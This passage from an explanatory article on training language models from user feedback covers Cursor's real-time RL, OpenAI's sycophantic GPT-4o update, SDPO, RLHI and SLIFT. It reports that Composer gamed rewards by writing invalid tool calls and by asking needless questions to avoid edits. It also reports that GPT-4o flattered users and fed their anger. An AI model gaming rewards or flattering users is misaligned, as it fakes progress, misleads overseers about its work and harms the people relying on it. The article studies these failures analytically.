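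GitHub Copilot once handled the same problem with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trains the model that makes the suggestions, which already has a detailed representation of the code. The method works only with on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

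The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they did the same amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to dismiss. The improvement came mainly from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

### Surviving edits in Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands by itself, so its users judge larger pieces of work. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on live users removes the need to simulate them.

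Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version of the model, converts their actions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that nearly all of it comes from the same version that is being updated. The rewards are still noisy, and the engineers need large batches to see any progress.

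In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these results without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to know how much difference a programmer would notice. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

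Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the model must write in the right format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by writing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

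Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which was safer because part of the reward came from edits. This was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour: Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never penalized the model for asking too many questions, so it would have edited code less and less if engineers hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

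Cursor Tab also receives a reward of zero when it suggests nothing. This works well because the programmer just keeps typing. For Composer, a reward of zero for doing nothing is too high, because the user has asked for work and is waiting for it.

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users come back only every few hours. Users would then give fewer judgments, but each would be about a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which could learn a company's coding habits without storing them in one person's profile or in the weights that serve everyone.

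### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users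 sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's experiment, adding a weight of 0.3 for heart reactions reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. OpenAI has not published its weights.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests tracked ratings, among other things. Because OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, a bias in the ratings could raise both the reward and the test result.

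OpenAI's account makes it plausible that the ratings contributed to the flattery, but it doesn't show how much. The company published it within a week of starting the rollback, and it doesn't describe retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings either. Meta's experiment is better evidence on this point because its three versions differed only in the weight of the heart score, and more weight made the model gushing and less helpful. But hearts are a more emotional signal than thumbs, so the effect of ratings may well be smaller.

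Later reporting suggests that users' preferences had been shaping GPT-4o long before April. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this signal barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some employees warned against overusing it. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, reports that by March OpenAI's leaders were already getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. If the problem began before April, the new ratings signal can explain only part of it.

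Accounts also differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the company overruled that team because A/B tests showed users coming back.

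OpenAI first explained the flattering update by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But the rate at which users return is a longer-term measure than a rating, and it also favoured the flattering model. Han and colleagues used the same measure to justify hearts as a signal. People return to things that are useful and to things they have become attached to, and a return rate counts both the same way.

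OpenAI also promised more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's personality, so that some matters of taste don't have to be trained into the weights all users share. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives less than a third as many sycophantic answers as earlier models. It is unclear from this figure whether a change in how OpenAI uses ratings contributed to the drop.

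### Feelings, results and delay

| Signal | Delay | Who supplies it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (Meta) | Moments | Few users, mostly in warm or personal conversations | A feeling, often about the whole chat |
| Thumbs rating (ChatGPT) | Moments | Users who choose to rate | A feeling, sometimes prompted by a visible fault |
| Choice between two answers (ChatGPT) | Moments | Users who see a pair and pick one | A preference before either answer has been put to use |
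| Accepted suggestion (Cursor Tab) | Seconds | Almost everyone who sees a suggestion | A quick judgment before the code has run |
| Edit that stays in the codebase (Composer) | Usually within an hour | Everyone whose code the agent edits | Partly a result |
| Coming back (Meta, OpenAI) | Days or weeks | Every account holder | Usefulness, habit or attachment |

A later signal can reflect more of what happened after the answer, but it is harder to trace to that answer. Han and colleagues warn that retention is difficult to model for this reason. An edit that stays in the codebase seems the best compromise among the signals in the table, because the programmer has had time to run the code and a developer can still tell which edit survived. A subtle bug can also survive, so survival doesn't prove quality.

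A thumbs-down is probably more reliable than a thumbs-up. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most complaints in conversation logs come from unsatisfactory answers. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find faults and give thumbs-up ratings little or no reward. Someone would have to check the complaints first, because some would be about correct refusals or unwelcome truths.

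### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each hack effectively alerts developers to a bug.

Cursor's examples support this only in part. A broken tool call may well have annoyed the user, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Engineers found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Similar monitoring works in simulations, where engineers training Composer 2 noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. They adjusted its rewards when such habits appeared.

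Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery soon after the full release by posting examples online, and OpenAI was also monitoring usage and feedback that weekend. Yet users in the A/B test had liked the same model. One possible reason is that a single flattering answer looks like a good answer to the person who receives it, and the pattern becomes obvious only when many people compare answers.

The argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", a condition that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues state themselves. Rewards based on user reactions come closer to meeting it for code than for business advice, because a program that doesn't run will annoy whoever needs it, while someone whose bad business plan the model praises may be happy for months. The argument also assumes that users respond honestly and that a model can't learn to single out the ones who are easiest to please. In simulated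 training, models have learned to do this.

A poor reward signal is more dangerous when a model is retrained quickly. OpenAI took about three days after the release began to recognise the problem. At Composer's fastest pace, a developer could release 14 new versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Fast retraining also lets developers correct a model quickly, but only if something other than the reward shows that it is getting worse. Meta had a separate helpfulness score, which counted against the version that earned the most hearts. At OpenAI, a few testers thought the model felt off, but the company gave more weight to users' approval.

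## Training experiments: turning follow-up messages into weight updates

Hearts, ratings and accepted edits reach a model as numbers. A follow-up message can also say what was wrong with an answer, and researchers have tried several ways to get that information into a model's weights. A message like "make it shorter" is hard to train on because it doesn't include the shorter answer.

The simplest way around this is to reduce each message to a grade. Peng and colleagues sorted the WildChat follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral level, and numbered the others from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). Because users so rarely praise an answer, a follow-up question that showed interest also counted as mildly positive. The resulting reward model, WildReward, estimates the chance that an answer would earn more than each grade and adds up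 these chances:

score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3).

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the score is 2.6, which is the expected grade.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 20,000 requests. In one version, the model wrote eight new answers to each request during training and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. In another version, it learned from four answers per request that it had written before training began, and its average reached only 58.6. The researchers suspect that answers written in advance stop resembling what the model would write as it changes. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found on-policy data critical when they trained models on their experience of text-based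 games. Lessons extracted from that experience worked much better than the raw records.

A grade discards the user's explanation, though. A complaint about length and a complaint about a wrong date may both get a 2, so the reward model has to learn the difference from thousands of other examples.

### Rescoring the old answer after the reply

A model can often fix its answer once it has read the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model without a reward model or a rewritten answer. Their method, SDPO, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without some extra information what it would have done with it. It has four steps:

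1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The software adds the reply to the original request and labels it as a future message that should guide the answer.
3. The model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its old answer, both with and without the reply.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the reply raised its probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

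The size of each change depends on a log-ratio. For token *i* of the answer, it is

*A*(*i*) = log P(token *i* | conversation, reply, earlier tokens) − log P(token *i* | conversation, earlier tokens).

If the reply cuts a token's probability from 40% to 10%, *A* is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. If the probability stays the same, *A* is 0 and the token has no effect on the weights.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint is no reason to avoid "YES", but it makes the comma much less likely, because the answer should have stopped after "YES". The probability of the words after the comma may fall less, since each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and a model that has already written "YES," has to continue somehow. A thumbs-down would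 count against the correct "YES" as much as against the unwanted explanation.

As with the models Liu and colleagues trained, the next user's request arrives without the complaint. This is harmless in the YES or NO example, where the original request already contained the instruction, but a model that learned from "make it shorter" would also shorten its answers to people who never asked for brevity.

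Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat in which users had corrected answers, asked for revisions or expressed dissatisfaction. Its 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up supplied about 50,000 replies. The benchmarks included AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which a stronger model judges the answers; IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify; and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

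| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, instruction-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

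Only Qwen3-4B's score on maths and coding clearly declined, and the same model gained the most on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what users say. Most of the other gains are small and have no reported margins of error, so some may be due to chance. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have inflated that model's results.

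The answers in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the small models might have been learning to imitate them. To rule this out, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers directly, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, not selected for feedback. Its AlpacaEval score still rose, to 50.7, but its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

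The method tolerates such data partly because irrelevant replies have little effect. In one example, a user gets a draft email and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The model's probability of writing each word of the email hardly changes when it is given this question, so the log-ratios are close to zero. However, some changes of subject produced slightly positive values, so the method may count it as weak approval when a user gives up on a bad answer and asks about something else, and most follow-up messages are new requests.

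How a user phrases a correction probably matters too. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 maths problems with a larger model as its critic. When the critic repeated the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty one, the log-ratio was sharply negative near the error. When the critic gave a complete alternative solution, the log-ratio was negative almost everywhere, even when the model's answer was right, because the alternative used different wording and notation. Feedback that called a step correct without repeating it also pushed the model away from that step. Average accuracy reached 35.8% with the targeted feedback and 30.6% with the alternative solutions, but the test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint.

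Users rarely copy out the parts of an answer they liked. If these results carry over, a user who pastes in their own version of a whole email may teach the model their phrasing as well as the correction.

### Does this maximise what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, under idealised assumptions, training on the log-ratio implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much the user values an answer.

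One assumption concerns users, who supposedly favour the replies that bring them the most value. The probability of a reply *o* to an answer *y* is proportional to its usual probability after such a request, multiplied by exp(*r*(*y*, *o*)), where *r*(*y*, *o*) is the reward when *o* follows *y*. The other assumption concerns the model. When it sees a reply, it should update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that answers more likely to provoke that reply become more probable. The researchers acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind these models, don't literally do this. Together the assumptions imply that the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the replies a user might send, equals

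*r*(*y*) − log *Z*(*y*).

Here *r*(*y*) is the answer's average reward, and *Z*(*y*) is the average of exp(*r*(*y*, *o*)) over the usual replies to such a request.

The second term weakens the argument because it also depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is worth exactly 5 units more than another, whatever the user says next. Both *r* and log *Z* are then 5 units higher for the better answer, so the difference cancels and training does not favor it. Even under these assumptions, then, the method can learn only about qualities of an answer that change what users say, which excludes errors that nobody notices.

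### Personalisation with simulated users

The same method can adapt a model to one person. In one trial, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and judged the summaries. It chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. These results matched or beat those of the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model's style soon reversed too.

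In a longer trial, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones. The preferences included a dislike of emojis and of filler praise such as "Good question." Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable.

These simulated users had no moods and held the same few preferences until the researchers changed them, so learning fast could only help a model. A real person who spends a week travelling and reading on a phone might send 50 requests for shorter answers. The method cannot tell whether those requests come from the trip or from a lasting change of taste.

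### Rewritten answers and personas

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which combines a user's latest message with evidence from earlier conversations. A language model first summarises each user's history in a short persona. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% seemed to prefer concise answers and 50% expansive ones, while the rest had no clear preference. If a shared update made the model brief because the first group kept asking for it, the larger second group would get worse answers.

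RLHI has two versions. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the user's persona in the prompt. The model can therefore learn to be brief for people whose personas mention brevity without becoming brief for everyone.

The second version covers requests that have no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona scores them. DPO then trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A "make it shorter" message from last month affects this training only if the persona reflects it.

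Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on logs from WildChat. To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. The users' complaints were therefore about different answers from the ones in the training data, which probably made the complaints less useful.

The test set was the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 used each user's earlier history to judge whether that user would prefer the model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones. Before training, Llama with a persona in its prompt won 31.3% of the time. It won 54.9% after training on rewrites made with the users' complaints, and 47.3% after training on fresh attempts made without them. Training with persona-based rewards gave a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for rewards that ignored the persona.

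On AlpacaEval, whose questions aren't tied to any particular user, the complaints made almost no difference: rewrites that used them scored 35.2, and fresh attempts scored 34.7. This suggests that a complaint mostly reflects the person who made it. The result also fits the losses Liu and colleagues saw on WildBench after training without personas.

Ten human judges, standing in for the original users, broadly agreed with o3. They preferred the two trained versions' answers to the untrained model's 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

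Most of the gain from rewrites depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the persona-reading reward model scored below the original answer, and used another technique to remove examples of low overall quality. Training improved the o3 test result by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 points without them. The reward model had been trained on conventional preference data, so the large gain reflects its scores as well as the users' judgment.

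Training on uncurated conversations hurt SDPO much less than it hurt the rewriting method. This is probably because rewriting produces a complete "better" answer even when the user's message is foolish or off-topic, while under SDPO an off-topic message barely changes the log-ratios.

Jin and colleagues also found that training on data from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 people, which matches what Peng and colleagues found for reward models. In a separate experiment on maths, simulated users said only which step looked wrong. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, so feedback can be useful even when the user doesn't know the right answer.

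### Feedback that spreads too far

A persona helps a model decide whose preference it is dealing with, but many preferences also apply only to certain tasks. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" and found that models tended to overgeneralise them, for example by also removing emojis from messages to friends.

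Their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to work out where an instruction applies. Suppose a user wants only code, without explanations, in reply to specific Python questions. GPT-4 writes requests to which the instruction applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python. It also writes similar-looking requests to which it doesn't apply, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set, from an existing collection, has nothing to do with the instruction. Training then minimises

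loss = DPO loss on relevant requests + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × imitation loss on similar-looking requests.

The DPO term trains the model to adopt the new behaviour, while the imitation terms, weighted by the two λ values, train it to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 instructions on Mistral 7B, measuring how much better the model followed each instruction where it applied and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. Putting the instruction in the prompt scored 0.68 on the first measure and 0.50 on the second. DPO on the relevant requests alone did badly on both, scoring 0.33 and 0.52. C3PO scored 0.56 and 0.15, so the model followed instructions somewhat less well than with prompting, but its behaviour changed far less where they didn't apply. For ten pairs of instructions, the researchers also trained a separate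 adapter for each instruction and added the two together. The combined model followed both instructions about as well as before.

C3PO starts from a clear rule, and in the emoji example the user also states where it applies. An ordinary reply such as "Make it shorter" doesn't specify which tasks or people it applies to, so a system that learns from such replies has to infer both.

### Fix, Spec and Null

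In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to infer a comment's scope from the original request. Their system, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate comments, because a single message may correct a date, ask for an analogy and request a poem. It then gives each comment one of three labels.

Let V(*x*) be the set of all fully valid answers to a request *x*, and let V(*x*; *c*) be the subset that also satisfies the comment *c*.

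- **Fix:** V(*x*; *c*) = V(*x*). Every valid answer already satisfies the comment, so an answer that doesn't is wrong or incomplete.
- **Spec:** V(*x*; *c*) is smaller than V(*x*) but not empty. The comment picks out some valid answers from among others.
- **Null:** The comment gives no reliable target, because it is ambiguous, irrelevant, in conflict with the request, or really a new request.

The labelling model marks a comment as a Fix if an answer must incorporate it to be fully valid, and as a Spec if an answer could be fully valid without it. Its instructions say not to treat a user's later comment as evidence that the original request required what the comment asks for. In the example above, the corrected date is a Fix, the analogy is a Spec and the poem is Null.

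SLIFT then trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns from Fix comments through a variant of SDPO that uses only those comments instead of the whole message. An extra loss term keeps it close to the model's original behaviour. The Specialist learns from Spec comments. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or writes a short note on what to change, and the Generalist makes the change. Neither adapter learns new behaviour from Null comments.

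Here is how the labels would probably apply to "make it shorter":

| Reason for the request | Label | What SLIFT would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The original request set a limit of 100 words | Fix | To keep to stated limits by default |
| The answer was padded | Probably Spec | To trim similar answers, if the Specialist can recognise the padding |
| This user always prefers brief answers | Spec | Nothing, unless the request or answer contains a hint |
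| The user was reading at a bus stop | Spec | Nothing, unless the request or answer contains a hint |
| The user also wanted a separate version to text to a friend | Null | Nothing |

The labelling model is given the original request and the comment but not the answer, so it can't distinguish the three Spec cases. It can't check whether the answer was padded, and a 600-word reply about a parking fine can be valid.

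The Specialist's training examples do include an answer, the new one from the Generalist. They include only refinements that something visible in the request or that answer makes relevant, and that don't assume a preference the user hasn't shown. In one test, a user wanted an email asking their manager for feedback on a dashboard. The Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan it. This is a sensible rule for emails to managers, and it can apply to any user.

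A question about a parking fine doesn't reveal a person's lasting preference for short answers, so SLIFT would discard that preference along with the detail about the bus stop. This protects other users, but the person has to ask for short answers again next time.

### How well the labels work

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on real and simulated feedback. The real feedback came from 15,000 examples in WildFB, the dataset behind WildReward. The simulated feedback came from *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 11 datasets of general, legal and academic tasks. A language model simulates the users during training, and the trained system is then tested on new tasks. Ai and colleagues found that existing memory software made poor use of feedback on the benchmark.

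The table shows results for Ministral3-14B. The MemoryBench column comes from training on simulated feedback and the other two from training on WildFB.

| Training | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 48.7 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| One label for each whole message | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Labels chosen without the original request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
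| Fix and Spec both trained into the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Spec comments discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist not taught to leave answers alone | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Scores drop most when the Specialist is never taught to leave an answer alone. On IFEval, that version did much worse than the untrained model, probably because its needless refinements broke instructions that the first answer had followed. With Qwen3-8B, leaving out this training reduced the score from 86.4 to 72.2.

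The evidence for keeping taste out of the default behaviour is weaker. With Ministral, training Spec comments into the Generalist worked about as well as discarding them. With Qwen3-8B, it scored clearly lower on AlpacaEval (44.6 compared with 47.0) but slightly higher on MemoryBench. Full SLIFT beat both alternatives on all three tests with either model.

Li and colleagues' poor results with SDPO conflict with the original study by Kleine Buening and colleagues. In the rerun, Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval, whereas the original study found gains on both. The rerun used different conversations and trained only an adapter, so it isn't an exact replication, and Li and colleagues have a competing method. But the original gains for Qwen3-8B were only one to three points, and the rerun suggests that they may not hold with different data or a different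 setup.

Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the comments in WildFB as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this test, only about a fifth of what real users said belonged in the default behaviour of a shared model. A stronger model checked 500 of the Fix labels, agreed with 84% and classed 9% as Spec. Those errors would make some users' tastes the default for everyone. Li and colleagues report no human review of the labels.

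The Specialist rarely applied what it had learned from real users. With Ministral, it changed 13% of answers on IFEval but only 2% on new requests from WildFB. Most of these users' refinements may be impossible to predict from the request alone, in which case a system needs information about the user.

### What each method keeps of the message

| Method | What remains of "make it shorter" | Who is affected |
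|---|---|---|
| WildReward | A low grade for the long answer | Everyone |
| SDPO | Lower probabilities for the tokens that made the answer long | Everyone, or one user who has a separate model |
| RLHI with rewrites | A shorter answer that the model learns to prefer, linked to a persona | Mainly users with similar personas |
| RLHI with persona-based rewards | Whatever the persona recorded | Mainly users with similar personas |
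| SLIFT | A labelled comment, which may become a rule for certain tasks | Everyone who brings such a task |

RLHI can preserve a user's taste for brevity in a persona, but it doesn't check whether a complaint reveals a fault that would bother any user. SLIFT does check this, but it has no way to store one user's taste. A developer could combine them by using SLIFT's labels to select shared updates and adding to the user's profile any Spec comments that the request doesn't explain. Neither group tried this. The profile would still need a way to tell lasting tastes from temporary ones, because a persona summarises everything in a user's history, including the week of travel.

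### What fixed benchmarks can't show

AlpacaEval and IFEval each use a fixed set of requests that aren't tied to particular users. They can show that training on replies hasn't ruined a model, but not whether it has imposed one group's tastes on another. If a model starts giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta, its score will hardly change unless the benchmark includes a request for pasta.

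Rare but serious failures can go undetected in the same way. None of the benchmarks used to test SDPO, RLHI or SLIFT measures whether the trained model still refuses dangerous requests, even though a few hundred complaints about refusals were enough to distort WildReward. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback.

Simulated users make learning look easier than it is. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. In MemoryBench, 97% of the simulated feedback passed, compared with 50% of the real feedback in WildFB, and matching the datasets by task type barely narrowed the gap. For tasks with a known solution, MemoryBench's software compares the model's answer with that solution before generating feedback, whereas real users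 usually ask because they don't know the answer.

A fixed test also doesn't measure how an update changes users' behavior. Once a deployed model changes, people ask it different things and complain about different faults, and those complaints shape the next update. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know the model learns from it. They also believe a continuous loop would bring major gains over their fixed dataset, but they didn't run one. Li and colleagues ran two rounds, in which Qwen3-8B's MemoryBench score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then to 54.9, but all the feedback came from simulated users.

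The test on each WildChat user's last five conversations comes closest to checking whether a model has learned something lasting about a person. But o3 guessed what the users would prefer, and none of them talked to the trained model. A developer with a live product could randomly assign users to a trained or an untrained version, as Meta did in its experiment with hearts, and check a month later whether the same people still had to ask for shorter answers.

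## Statistical models of lasting traits and temporary states

In a persona that summarises everything a user has ever asked for, requests from a week of travel count as much as a lifelong taste. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, because someone who reports feeling anxious may be an anxious person or may have an exam the next day. From the late 1980s, Rolf Steyer and others developed latent state-trait theory to separate lasting traits from temporary states. "Latent" means that researchers can't observe either one directly, so they infer both from repeated observations.

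### Trait, state and error

The theory splits every observation into three parts:

observation = trait + state + error.

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines error, trait and state using averages. If a developer could observe the same user many times in exactly the same situation, the average of those observations would be the user's true value in that situation. The error is the difference between a single observation and this true value. The trait is the average of the user's true values over all the situations they might be in, and the state is the difference between the true value in one situation and the trait.

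At the bus stop, the user's true value was 60 words. If the software estimates 75 words from "make it shorter", the error is +15.

Researchers need several measurements on the same occasion to tell a temporary state from measurement error. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, used data from 114 working adults who rated themselves on six adjectives, such as "glorious" and "brilliant", up to 20 times over two weeks. If all six of a person's ratings rise together one afternoon, the rise counts as a temporary state in the model. If only one rises, the change is probably error. Ratings that stay high for the full two weeks suggest a trait. For an AI assistant, several messages in one session can serve as the ratings, and sessions on different days can serve as the occasions.

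### How much one session reveals

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)).

Var is the variance, which measures how widely values spread. An ICC of 1 would mean each user always wants the same thing, and an ICC of 0 would mean users don't differ in the long run.

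Averaging over several sessions makes the trait easier to see. The trait is the same in every session, while states and errors partly cancel out. If ρ is the ICC and a developer averages one observation from each of *n* independent sessions, the trait's variance stays at ρ and the rest shrinks from 1 − ρ to (1 − ρ)/*n*. The share of variation in the average that reflects the trait is therefore

reliability = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

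Nacke and Mayer use "reliability" more broadly, to cover both trait and state, because both are real, unlike error. A developer deciding what to keep in a profile needs the narrower meaning used here.

The reliability also determines how far to trust a user's own average. The best estimate of the trait starts at the population average and moves only part of the way toward what the user has done so far:

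estimate = population average + reliability × (user's average − population average).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls unusual results toward the average. Suppose users want 300 words on average, one user's requests repeatedly indicate 100, and ρ is 0.27.

| Sessions so far | Reliability | Estimate of the user's trait | How far the latest session moves the estimate toward itself |
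|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 246 words | 27% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 195 words | 18% |
| 11 | 0.80 | 139 words | 7% |

After one session, the profile should move by 54 words rather than 200. The assistant should still write 100 words in that session, because the user asked for them, and apply shrinkage only to the length it assumes next time.

An ICC of 0.27 is realistic for moods and momentary behaviour. According to *Momentary PERMA*, a paper on measuring well-being in daily life, such measures typically have ICCs between 0.20 and 0.50. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* reports figures very close to the worked example. In one wave of that study, students' enjoyment had an ICC of 0.271 for a single report and a reliability of 0.810 for each student's average, which corresponds to 11 or 12 reports per student by the formula above. But neither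 study measured what people want from an AI assistant, and preferences about answer length may be more or less steady than enjoyment of a lesson.

### Why a long conversation isn't enough

The formula counts sessions, and it would be a mistake to count messages instead. To see why, suppose that of the variation in single messages, 0.27 comes from traits, 0.33 from states and 0.40 from error. These are assumed figures. Suppose also that a state lasts for a whole session, while each message has its own error. With *s* sessions and *m* messages in each,

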